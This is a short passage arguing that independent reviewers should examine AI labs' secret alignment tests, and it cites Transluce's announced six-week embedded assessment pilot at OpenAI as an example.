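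Readers of a public report cannot check the answer key to a set of secret questions, so someone independent has to read the test itself. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar six-week project, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and assess the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment tests. Such a review can find errors that would not show in a summary, and it need not create another copy of the tests if the staff work only on OpenAI's machines.
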